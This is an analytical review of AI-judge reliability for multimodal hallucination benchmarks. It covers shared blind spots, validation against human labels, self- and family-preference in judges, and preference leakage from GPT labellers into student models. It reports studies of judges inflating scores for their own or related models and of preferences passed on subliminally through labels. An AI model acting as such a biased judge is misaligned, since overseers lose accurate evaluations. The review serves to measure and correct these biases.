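A judge can reward a false statement even when it correctly identifies what is in the image. For example, it may recognise the folded towel on the windowsill but still prefer a fuller answer that mentions a cat. A better judging procedure may correct this preference. If the judge mistakes the towel for a cat, it has a blind spot, and instructing it to prioritise accuracy will not help. The blind spot is shared if the labeller makes the same mistake.

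Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a way to tell these cases apart. They took correct responses and changed a visual detail, such as a colour, count or position, while leaving the reasoning intact. They had the judge compare the correct and altered versions, and also asked it directly about the detail. If it got both wrong, they classed the error as one of perception. If it answered the question correctly but still failed to prefer the correct response, they concluded that it had followed the response's text over its own perception.

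Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, made the wrong choice in 30.5% of comparisons. This includes 14.0% where it had misperceived the image and 16.4% where it had answered the direct question correctly but still chose wrongly. For Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained as a judge, these two types of error occurred in 9.4% and 14.1% of comparisons. Both models are small, so the proportions may differ for GPT-4o.

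The same test can reveal shared blind spots if the labeller answers the direct questions too. If the labeller and the judge both mistake the towel on the windowsill for a cat, the judge cannot catch the labeller's error. If both identify the towel but still prefer the answer with the cat, they share a preference for the fuller text. One correct answer may be a lucky guess, so asking each question in several forms is better.

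A judge's average accuracy is a poor measure of how many errors it shares with the labeller. Suppose both models are 90% accurate, each wrong about 100 of the same 1,000 visual details. If their errors are independent, the judge will miss about 10 of the labeller's 100 errors. If they are wrong about the same details, it will miss all 100.

Different models' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because models tend to expect the objects that usually appear in a scene. RLHF-V measured how often models hallucinated the ten objects most common in living rooms, such as books and couches. GPT-4V's average rate for these objects was 8.2% across all test images and 19.4% on images of living rooms. LLaVA-1.5's rate rose from 25.2% to 41.8% and Qwen-VL's from 24.5% to 34.5%. A GPT judge might well make the same assumptions as a GPT-4V labeller, but an unrelated judge might too, so agreement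 between judges from different families does not rule out shared errors. Checking for these errors requires people or independent annotations of the images.

### Validating the judge on human labels

Researchers often validate a judge by comparing its scores with human scores across many models. *Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this for several hallucination benchmarks, using 20 versions of nine open models. With GPT-4o as the judge, MMHal-Bench's scores had a correlation of 0.75 with human evaluation. The team's own benchmark, HQH, reached 0.96. HQH's judge first checks whether the main answer matches the reference and then counts any additional claims that contradict the image, which is a more definite task than choosing a rating.

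A high correlation suggests that a judge ranks models well in general, but the judge can still be wrong about a particular student. If it overrated one of the 20 models, the correlation might hardly change. To validate a gain, people need to label answers from both the base model and the student, then count the judge's errors separately for each.

Let $h$ be the true hallucination rate, $m$ the share of hallucinated answers the judge misses, and $f$ the share of sound answers it wrongly flags. The rate the judge reports is

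$$r = h(1-m) + (1-h)f$$

If $m$ and $f$ are the same for the base model and the student, the reported gain is the true gain multiplied by $1-m-f$. For example, if $m$ and $f$ are both 10%, a true improvement of 10 points appears as 8. As long as $m+f$ is below 1, error rates that are the same for both models make a gain look smaller but cannot create one.

A judge can report an improvement that didn't happen if its error rates differ between the base model and the trained one. Suppose each model gives 100 answers, 60 of which contain hallucinations. For the base model, the judge catches 54 of the 60 and wrongly flags 4 of the 40 sound answers, so it reports a hallucination rate of 58%. The trained model writes more persuasively, so the judge catches only 45 of its 60 while still wrongly flagging 4 sound answers. The reported rate falls 9 points to 49%, though the true rate is still 60%. The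 judge agrees with the human labels on 85.5% of all 200 answers, which might look good enough if nobody calculated agreement separately for each model.

Once the error rates are known, the formula can be turned round to estimate the true rate:

$$h = \frac{r-f}{1-m-f}$$

For the student, this gives $(0.49-0.10)/(1-0.25-0.10) = 0.60$, so the gain disappears.

The estimate's precision depends on how many answers humans label. With 100 labelled answers from each model, the judge's miss rates in this example would be 10% and 25%, but the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 2 to 28 points. With 400 from each, it would run from about 8 to 22. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so labelling every answer from both models takes 192 labels and gives the human-labelled hallucination rates directly.

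Annotators should see the image but not the judge's verdict or which model wrote each answer, and the two models' answers should appear in shuffled order. The instructions should also say how to label plausible inferences, such as a claim that someone is about to make tea. Otherwise, annotators who agree about what the image shows may still label the same answer differently.

Human labels contain errors too. Zou and colleagues found so many in their two benchmarks that they reviewed and corrected the labels before testing any judges. In one case, annotators had preferred an answer that reported a single track in the snow when several were plainly visible.

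Careful annotators may also disagree. Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, studied a dataset in which three people marked the exact hallucinated characters in each response. Of the characters that anyone marked, 80–86% were marked by only one person. Some of that disagreement is about where an error begins and ends, so people should agree more often on whether a whole answer contains a hallucination, but one annotator per answer is still too few.

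The same team found that disagreement among judges can show where more annotators would help. They ran five judges from four model families on the responses. On average, 0.11 of the three annotators had marked a character of text that no judge flagged, compared with 0.74 for characters flagged by two judges and 2.07 for those flagged by all five. A random sample of the answers on which the judges agree still needs extra human labels, because judges with a shared blind spot will agree and be wrong.

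## Measuring whether a judge favours its own family

Human labels can show that a judge makes more errors in the student's favour than in the base model's, but not whether the judge's family is the cause. Researchers investigate this by testing for self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own text higher than it deserves, and family preference, the same tendency towards text from other models in its family. Neither term covers a student, which usually belongs to a different family and has merely learned from GPT-labelled data. But if GPT judges did not favour text that GPT models wrote, they would be unlikely to favour a student for imitating it.

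### Why ranking itself first is not evidence of bias

Suppose a GPT judge compares GPT answers with another model's and prefers the GPT answer in 70 of 100 pairs. The judge has inflated GPT's total by 10 points if careful readers prefer the GPT answer in only 60 pairs, but has not inflated it if they also prefer it in 70. A weak model can favour itself and still rank itself last, for example by choosing its own answer in 30 of 100 pairs when readers would choose it in 20.

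A judge's verdicts on its own text are therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of how good that text is. The studies below differ mainly in where they get that estimate.

### Holding the candidate fixed

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) uses other judges as the baseline for each judge. Models from four open-weight families answered 194 text prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders. Four families make six pairs, so the design produced 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own text, so the study measures family preference, not self-preference.

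Each comparison divides one point between two answers. An answer gets the whole point if the judge picks it in both orders, and each gets half a point if the verdict changes when the order is reversed. A family's support from a judge is the average number of points that judge gives the family's answers.

A judge's bias toward its own family can be measured by comparing its support for that family's answers with other judges' support for them. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 0.620 on average, and the other three judges gave them 0.544, a lift of 0.076. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for different families gives a difference more than twice as large, 0.160, because it gave the other families' answers only 0.460 on average. That comparison doesn't account for the other judges also rating Qwen answers highly.

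| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Support from the other judges | Lift | Naive comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |

Yi shows the opposite error. The Yi judge gave Yi answers about the same support as it gave other models' answers, so it looks impartial, but the other judges rated the Yi answers much lower. The Yi judge favoured its own family as much as the Qwen judge did.

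The algebra shows what goes wrong. In this balanced design, the support that judge family $j$ gives candidate family $c$ is

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is the candidate's general strength and $\gamma_{jc}$ is any extra support from that particular judge. For a family $f$, the two comparisons work out as

$$\text{naive} = \tfrac{4}{3}\,(b_f + \gamma_{ff}), \qquad \text{lift} = \tfrac{4}{3}\,\gamma_{ff}$$

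The naive figure, unlike the lift, includes the candidate's strength. For Qwen, strength accounts for 0.084 of the naive figure of 0.160. For Yi, it lowers the naive figure by 0.080, almost exactly cancelling the bias.

When Qwen and Yi answers compete, the "other" judges include the Yi judge, which may favour Yi. If all four judges favour their own families equally, this inflates each lift by a factor of 4/3, so a quarter of the lift comes from rival judges marking the candidate down. The average lift across the four families is 6.7 percentage points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4), which would then correspond to about 5 points against judges related to neither answer. For a GPT-labelled student, the comparison judge should likewise be unrelated to the base model.

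The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. It stayed positive under all 72 variations of the analysis that Awuni and colleagues tried, but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Dropping the Qwen judge reduced the average effect from 6.7 to 3.7 points. In 55.4% of pairs, the judges changed their verdict when the order of the answers changed. Counting those pairs as ties removes any family preference they contained. Among pairs with stable verdicts the effect was 21.1 points, but those pairs are a selected group in which some judges appear far more often than others.

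### Quality and familiarity

The other judges might be wrong about quality in the same way, so Awuni and colleagues also used human labels. Two annotators compared 400 pairs without knowing which models had written the answers, and agreed on 266. The team could match 248 of these to verdicts from all four judges. In a regression on those pairs, sharing a family with the judge multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.45 (a coefficient of 0.370). Adding the human verdict as a control should have shrunk the coefficient if judges preferred their own families' answers only because those answers were better, but it rose slightly to 0.382.

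However, the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs, and controlling for such a noisy measure of quality removes only part of the quality difference. The result makes it unlikely that quality explains the whole lift, but quality could still explain part of it.

Familiarity is a more promising explanation. Language models tend to find text by related models easier to predict, meaning they assign its tokens higher probabilities. In this study, the judges gave tokens in same-family answers a typical probability of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for answers from other families. When the team added this difference in predictability to the regression, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

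That does not mean familiarity causes 61% of the bias. In this kind of regression, adding a variable can change the other coefficients even if that variable explains none of the effect. A third factor, such as training on similar data, could make text both more predictable and more appealing to the judge. Predictable text may also be better in ways the judge is right to reward. Awuni and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

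*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites earlier work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that judges gave higher scores to more predictable text, whoever had written it. If so, a judge could favour a student model that has learned a GPT model's phrasing, even if the student belongs to another family.

### Evidence on proprietary judges

Awuni and colleagues tested only open-weight judges, so their 6.7-point figure may not apply to GPT-4. *Play Favorites* (2025), which included GPT judges, reports that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama also had the smallest lift in Awuni and colleagues' study.

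Newer models show a similar pattern. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to judge whether responses were acceptable. Even after adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate, the analysis found that judges were somewhat less likely to reject a response from their own family. The estimate pools the three families, so it doesn't show how much of the leniency came from GPT-5.4.

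Self-preference is less consistent. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 text models on pairs of answers that the outside judges GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. They counted how often a model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when both answers came from other models. This subtraction removes a judge's general tendency to give firm verdicts.

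Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured other models and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Seven models did not meet the study's threshold for recognising clearly better answers, which makes their results hard to interpret, but the other 13 were also divided.

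The method depends on ratings from GPT-5 and Gemini to identify equally good answers. If those ratings were too high for Claude's answers, Claude could appear biased against itself even if its own lower scores were accurate. Because GPT-5's ratings were part of the standard, the study did not test any GPT model for self-preference.

### Subtracting a trusted judgment

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, proposed a more direct measure, the DBG score. It is the rate at which a judge prefers its own answers minus the rate at which a trusted "gold" judgment prefers them:

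$$\text{DBG} = w_{\text{judge}} - w_{\text{gold}}$$

The gold judgment is the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. On 100 pairs that people also judged, it matched the human verdict 74% of the time. The overall win rates were closer, with the stronger model's answers winning 66% of pairs under the gold judgment and 63% under the human one.

In one of the study's comparisons, whether Qwen2.5-72B appeared to favour its own answers depended on the reference. Qwen preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B in 52.3% of pairs. Llama preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0% of the same pairs, which suggests that Qwen favoured itself by 2.3 points. But Llama was judging its own answers too, so it was a poor neutral reference. Under the gold judgment, Qwen's answers were better in 54.5% of pairs, which gives a DBG score of −2.2.

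Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to favour itself, choosing its own answers in 96.6% of decided pairs, compared with 88.0% for the gold judgment. But Haiku's verdict changed with the order of the answers in more than 45% of pairs, and the study excluded those pairs. The remaining pairs may be ones in which Haiku's answer was plainly better, which would raise the rate at which it chose itself even without bias.

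Measuring a GPT judge this way requires gold labels made without a GPT model, or the bias would partly cancel. Human labels meet that requirement, but people and language models may prefer different kinds of answers. If all judges favour long answers more than people do, each will seem to favour a family that writes long answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judges, corrects for this by measuring how much more often a judge prefers a related model than people do, then subtracting the average excess among six control judges. If a GPT judge preferred GPT answers 9 points more often than people did and the control judges preferred them 6 points more often, the remaining 3 points would count as favouritism.

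The other 6 points in that example would still be error. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* found that models share a preference for text written by models, but detected no extra preference for their own writing. A student that learned to write more like a GPT model could therefore score higher under judges from any family.

### Philautia-Eval: twelve models scoring one another's captions

All of these studies used text. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that see images, using a method called Philautia-Eval. Twelve vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs. All twelve then scored all 54,000 captions from 0 to 100 (rescaled to 0–1), once with human-written reference captions and once without, which produced 1,296,000 scores.

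For each setting, the team averaged the scores into a table with a row for each caption writer and a column for each judge. The raw averages are misleading because some judges give much higher scores than others. Across all writers, DeepSeek-VL2's scores averaged 0.819 and Molmo's only 0.490, so a score of 0.70 is below average for DeepSeek-VL2 but above average for Molmo.

The team therefore standardized each column by subtracting the judge's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. Each number then showed how a judge rated a writer relative to the other writers. Good writers still had high numbers from most judges, so the team standardized each row in the same way. The result shows how a judge rated a writer relative to the other judges, as in the fixed-candidate comparison. The diagonal of the table shows how each model rated its own captions, and a positive value means that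 it rated them more favourably than the judges did on average.

All twelve values were positive, both with and without reference captions. If the models had no self-preference, about half should have been negative. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest value, 3.02 with references, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 2.64. GPT-4o was among the lowest, at 0.55 with references and 1.08 without.

In one hallucinated caption, Gemini 2.5 Pro described some wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the picture. Most judges scored the caption below their usual average, but Gemini gave it a perfect 1.000. It may have favoured its own phrasing or misread the photograph the same way twice. The standardized scores combine both causes, so self-preference in this study can include repeated errors in reading the image as well as a preference for the judge's own phrasing.

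Koyama and colleagues also found signs of preference between related models. Four of the twelve models use a Qwen language model, and 9 of the 12 scores these four gave one another were positive. Only one of the 495 possible groups of four had more than 9 positive scores. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models, with values of 1.40 and 1.30. One reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and its component for connecting images to text, and the other was trained partly on descriptions that a LLaVA-NeXT model wrote.

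These patterns suggest that shared components or data can create a preference even between models from different developers. They don't show whether GPT-4o favours GPT-4V's text, because GPT-4o was the only GPT model in the study. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other strongly, although neither is known to descend from the other.

The standardized units make it hard to say how large any of these preferences is. Suppose eleven judges all give a writer 0.50 and the writer gives itself 0.51. Because only its own score differs, row standardization turns the 0.51 into about 3.3, the highest value possible with twelve judges. A score of 0.90 would also become 3.3. InternVL2.5-8B's 3.02 therefore shows that it scored its own captions unusually high compared with the other judges, but not by how many points. One outlying judge can also make a writer's self-preference look smaller. Qwen2.5-VL-7B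 had the lowest value with references, 0.49, but LLaVA-1.5 had rated Qwen's captions exceptionally badly, and the value rose to 0.93 when Koyama and colleagues left LLaVA-1.5 out. They conclude that GPT-4o's self-preference is relatively low, because it was the only judge whose value for its own captions lay within one standard deviation of its average across all writers.

A one-sentence caption of about a dozen words also has little room for headings, hedges or a recognisable way of organising an answer, all of which could matter on MMHal-Bench. Under the scoring prompt, judges had to penalise excess information, whereas MMHal-Bench gives higher ratings to informative answers. Longer answers could increase self-preference by giving a judge more of its own style to recognise, but they also contain more claims to check, so real quality differences could outweigh that preference. Koyama and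 colleagues acknowledge that they did not test question answering.

### GPT-5.4 choosing its own answers over gold ones

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested longer answers in *VIABLE*. Their benchmark pairs video clips with questions that blind or partially sighted people might ask about their surroundings. In 10,595 cases, the judge compared its own answer with the dataset's gold answer in both orders. GPT-5.4 chose its own answer both times in 94.2% of cases and the gold answer both times in 1.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose its own in 73.3%.

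Zhao and colleagues treat these figures as self-preference rates, but GPT-5.4's answers may have been better than the gold ones. The gold answers are the ones supplied with each dataset, which need not be the best possible, and in one of the three collections another vision-language model wrote them. No independent judge scored GPT-5.4's answers against the gold ones, so the 94.2%, like the naive comparison of Qwen's support, doesn't separate self-preference from answer quality.

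Another result from the benchmark makes a preference for length alone an unlikely cause. When Zhao and colleagues padded gold answers with redundant text, GPT-5.4 chose the longer version both times in only 2.9% of pairs. It could still have overvalued extra detail that was not redundant, a bias that Zou and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

When GPT-5.4 compared a gold answer with a copy containing a planted error, it chose the gold answer in both orders only 65.4% of the time, so it could have missed many mistakes in its own answers. In their study of text tasks with checkable answers, Chen and colleagues found that harmful self-preference persists especially on questions the judge itself answers badly.

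Having a second judge score the same pairs could settle much of this. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 also chose GPT-5.4's answer over the gold one in 90% of cases, the lift would be only about 4 points. If it did so in 60%, the lift would be 34 points, and human labels on the pairs where the judges disagreed would show which judge was more accurate. Claude's existing 73.3% can't be used for this comparison because it comes from Claude judging its own answers.

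### An apparent counterexample from Gemini

Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, seem to have found the opposite of family preference. They had several programs add fog, rain, snow or darkness to photographs taken from cars, and asked three judges whether the results looked realistic and kept the rest of the scene intact. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 65.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's rain images, compared with an average of 86.7% across all three judges. For snow, the figures were 65.0% and 85.8%. Ruck and colleagues call this self-critical behaviour.

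But Gemini was stricter about every program's images. Overall, it accepted 43.8% of the edited images, compared with 75.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 72.2% for GPT-4o. A test for family bias should therefore check whether Gemini was unusually strict about images from its own family.

Across all four conditions, Claude and GPT-4o accepted 98.1% of the Gemini-made images and Gemini accepted 74.4%, a drop of 23.7 points. For images from the other five programs, the drop averaged about 32 points. On that measure, Gemini was about 8 points more lenient towards its own family than its general strictness would predict.

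Those 8 points are weak evidence of favouritism. Gemini was even more lenient towards images from Qwen, where the drop was only 14.7 points. The rule-based programs also make the average harder to interpret. Claude and GPT-4o accepted fewer than 40% of the images from these programs, so the drop could not exceed 40 points however strict Gemini was.

The study also reports that GPT-4o did not favour OpenAI's images, but its figures conflict. In one table, GPT-4o accepted about 86% of those images on average. Another gives a combined acceptance rate of 97.5% for GPT-4o and Claude, which is possible only if GPT-4o accepted at least 95%.

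## Estimating how much of a labeller's taste reaches the student

A GPT judge that favours GPT text will favour a student only if the student has learned the features that the judge scores highly. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., ICLR 2026) measured this effect in text models. None of its experiments involved images, so applying its results to vision-language students trained to hallucinate less requires justification.

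### How the leakage score works

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then used SFT to train a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. They started from the pre-trained versions of both models because the instruction-tuned versions might already have learned from other models' text. The three students trained from each model therefore differed only in which labeller had written their training answers.

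The students answered questions from two text benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 difficult questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions). The judges compared two students at a time. When one student had learned from GPT-4o and the other from Gemini, both GPT-4o and Gemini judged the same answers. If GPT-4o then chose the GPT-4o-trained student more often than Gemini did, answer quality could not explain the difference.

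For one student, let $a$ be its win rate under the related judge and $b$ its win rate under the other judge. The study measures how far $a$ lies above the average of the two, as a fraction of that average, and the expression simplifies:

$$\frac{a-\frac{a+b}{2}}{\frac{a+b}{2}}=\frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

The leakage score is the mean of this quantity over the two students. Suppose the GPT-trained student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge and 40% when Gemini is. Its result is $(0.60-0.40)/(0.60+0.40)$, or 20%. If there are no ties, the Gemini-trained student wins 60% under Gemini and 40% under GPT-4o, so its result is also 20%, and the leakage score is 20%.

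In one of the real comparisons, on AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o preferred the GPT-trained Mistral student to the Gemini-trained one 55.1% of the time, while Gemini preferred it 36.8% of the time. GPT-4o's rate is 19.9% higher than the average of the two judges' rates. The same calculation for Gemini and the Gemini-trained student gives 16.9%, and the leakage score is the average of the two results, 18.4%.

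When the students are about evenly matched, the score is close to the gap between the two judges in percentage points, but it doesn't show which judge is responsible. In the 60/40 example, if careful readers were evenly split, each judge would be adding 10 points to its own student. If readers agreed with GPT-4o, Gemini would be adding all 20 points to its own student.

Li and colleagues had three annotators compare answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions. Measured against the annotators' majority verdicts, Gemini's verdicts were the most biased towards its own students, followed by GPT-4o's and then LLaMA's. GPT-4o therefore probably accounts for less than half of the score it shares with Gemini.

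### The result depends on the pair of judges

The table gives average scores over the two benchmarks. Li and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth judge in a follow-up experiment.

| Labellers, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
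| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The leakage score for GPT-4o and LLaMA is close to zero. This may be because neither judge favours its own students much, but the score would also be near zero if both favoured the same student. Suppose readers are evenly split between two students, while GPT-4o and LLaMA both choose the GPT-trained one 60% of the time. Then $a$ equals $b$ and the score is zero, even though both judges differ from readers by 10 points. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* found that models share preferences of this kind.

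For a Mistral student trained on GPT-4o's answers, the estimate ranges from about zero to 24%, depending on which other judge is used. To limit costs, Li and colleagues ran most of their follow-up experiments only on Mistral students with GPT-4o and Gemini. This pair has the highest score for Mistral, so the results for training method, relatedness and data mix are probably towards the high end too.

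The scores also depend on the wording of the judge's prompt. Rewording it raised the GPT-4o and Gemini score on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7% and lowered the AlpacaEval score from 18.4% to 16.5%. Repeating the experiment three times changed the scores much less, so they are stable only when the prompt stays the same.

### Learning from the labeller's text or from its verdicts

Hallucination training uses both labeller-written text and labeller verdicts, so the most useful follow-up trained students on verdicts alone. The team first trained Mistral on instruction data written by people. They then sampled two responses to each prompt, had GPT-4o or Gemini choose the better one, and trained the student on the resulting pairs with DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for SFT on the labeller's own answers. When they put four of the labeller's answers in an untrained model's prompt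 as examples, the score was −2.7%.

The 23.6% and 5.2% results differ in training data as well as in training method. The SFT students learned from sentences the labeller wrote, while the DPO students learned only from its choices. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using text written by the student in both cases, and found that DPO passed on more of the labeller's preference than SFT did. The student, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote sequences of numbers, and a copy of the same model, instructed to love a particular animal, chose between them. When the animal was a cat, DPO raised the student's preference for cats by 5.47 points over a control, while SFT on the preferred sequences raised it by 0.90. The low leakage from the labeller's choices in Li and colleagues' study is therefore more likely to come from the absence of labeller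 text than from any safeguard in DPO.

Li and colleagues did not test DPO on pairs in which the labeller wrote the preferred response, a common design in hallucination training. One result from the VLFeedback study suggests that such pairs can pass on a style. As a baseline, the study trained Qwen-VL-Chat with DPO on pairs that always treated GPT-4V's response as the preferred one. On MME, a benchmark that requires answers in a set format, the student tended to write detailed responses instead, and its perception score fell from 1,439 to 1,210. The OPA-DPO study found that DPO alone hardly raised the probability of GPT-4V's exact revisions. Both findings can hold, since a student can learn to write at length without becoming likely to reproduce any particular sentence.

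A labeller's written explanations may also pass its preferences to the student. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a Mistral-7B model that was trained to judge from GPT-4's feedback and then ranked GPT-4's responses too highly. The bias remained when the researchers kept only the training examples that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo had labelled the same way, so GPT-4's written feedback is a likelier source than its labels. VLFeedback also includes GPT-4V's explanations, but Silkie's DPO training used only the preference pairs.

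### Hidden preferences in a labeller's choices

The cat experiment raises the possibility that verdicts can transmit preferences that nobody could detect by reading the data. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much this depends on the judge and student being related. Their students wrote invented syllables or numbers, and a judge given a favourite animal scored the output. The students then trained by reinforcement learning on those scores alone. When the judge was built from the student's own base model, the student picked up a preference for the animal in 17 of 46 valid experiments, though the shifts were usually small. They detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family.

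Vision-language models can acquire hidden preferences in a similar way. In *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a model trained to prefer owls chose one of eight almost identical versions of each training photograph, while the human-written captions stayed the same. A Qwen3-VL student trained on those choices named the owl as its favourite in 39.1% of answers, compared with 28.6% for a student trained on a neutral model's choices. In three other models, the rise was between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points. The model choosing the images and the student always started from the same checkpoint.

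A GPT labeller and a LLaVA or Qwen student do not share such a starting point, so this hidden route is probably unimportant for the students considered here. Kim and Choi's null result does not rule it out, because their study could have missed a small effect. The result also does not apply to visible preferences, such as a taste for longer responses, which a student from any family can learn.

### Closer relations leak more

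Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the labeller, using SFT students throughout.

| Relation between labeller and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
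| Same family, older series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance experiments, a Mistral model trained on data from GPT-4o or Gemini generated the training data for a second Mistral model. The original labeller still favoured the second model nearly as much as one trained directly on its own data. A response can therefore carry a GPT model's style even if no GPT model wrote it. This matters for VLFeedback, whose model pool includes LLaVA models trained on GPT-written data.

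In the same-series comparison, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students trained on text from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The older-series judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are also weaker models, which could account for some of the fall to 2.8%. If half of a judge's verdicts were random, a true 60/40 split between judges would appear as 55/45, and the score would drop from 20% to 10% with no change in favouritism. An old GPT model may therefore not be a safe judge for a student that learned from a new one.

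### Student size, data mix and type of question

Smaller students generally had higher leakage scores. Among LLaMA-3 students, the score fell from 26.8% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 23.4% for the 8-billion one. The pattern was less regular for Qwen-2.5: the 3-billion-parameter student had the highest score, 35.4%, and the 14-billion one had 27.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that small models learn mainly what recurs throughout the data, such as format. Most students in hallucination research have 7 or 13 billion parameters, so size is unlikely to explain much of the variation in leakage among them.

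Diluting the labeller's text reduced leakage but did not remove it. The team kept the training set at 30,000 examples and replaced some of the labeller's answers with answers written by humans or by a variety of other models, leaving the labeller's share at 10%, 30%, 50% or 70%. The leakage score rose with that share, and there was no clear threshold below which leakage disappeared.

Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as those in mathematics, and higher on writing and programming. It was also lower where a judge gave completeness as its reason than where it gave something more subjective, such as fairness. Most MMHal-Bench questions, including those about counts and colours, have a definite answer. Its holistic descriptions are closer to writing tasks, because many answers can be accurate and the judge has more freedom in choosing between them.

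### Judges do not recognise their own students

A judge might favour its students because it recognises their writing. Li and colleagues asked each judge whether a given response came from a student trained on its data. In a second test, they asked which of two responses came from that student. GPT-4o was right 41.0% of the time in the first test and 52.0% in the second. Gemini scored 53.2% and 44.2%, and LLaMA 41.8% and 29.8%. Most of these figures are close to or below chance.

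Yet the responses contained recognisable traces of the labeller. The team trained BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, on 80% of the responses and tested it on the rest. BERT correctly identified which of the three students wrote a response 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing.

A judge's failure to recognise a student is therefore no evidence that its scores are fair. If a comparable vision-language student has been trained on another labeller's feedback, a better first test is to train a classifier to tell the two students' answers apart. If it can't, there is less reason to suspect that style has leaked. Even if it can, the judge may not reward the difference. Li and colleagues found that rewriting responses to remove their style or format reduced leakage in the pairs where it was highest, which suggests that at least some of these traces do affect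 the judges.

### From text students to vision-language students

Both conditions needed for circular evaluation to inflate a hallucination score have been observed in vision-language models. Koyama and colleagues found self-preference among judges that see images, and the MME result shows a student acquiring GPT-4V's tendency towards detail. How much the two together raise the score depends on what the labeller contributed.

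Ranking-only feedback resembles the 5.2% condition. Silkie is close to that condition but probably shows somewhat more leakage, because some of VLFeedback's pairs include GPT-4V's own response, usually as the preferred one.

Corrections written by a GPT model are closer to the 23.6% condition, especially when the student goes through an SFT stage. OPA-DPO is the clearest case. Yang and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter student's average KL divergence from its base model was 0.276 after SFT and 0.371 at the end of training. Its MMHal-Bench rating rose from 2.01 to 2.41 after SFT and to 2.83 after DPO, so about half the gain came before DPO. Leakage could have contributed to that first half, although SFT on corrected facts should also make the student more accurate.

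OPA-DPO still differs from the text experiment in ways that should reduce leakage. GPT-4V made minimal revisions that kept many of the student's own words, and the reference answers came from RLAIF-V, so the training data is more like a mix with a modest share of labeller text. TL-DPO should leak even less because the text part of its loss covers only the corrected words. POVID matches neither condition because GPT-4V's insertions appear in the responses the student learns to avoid.

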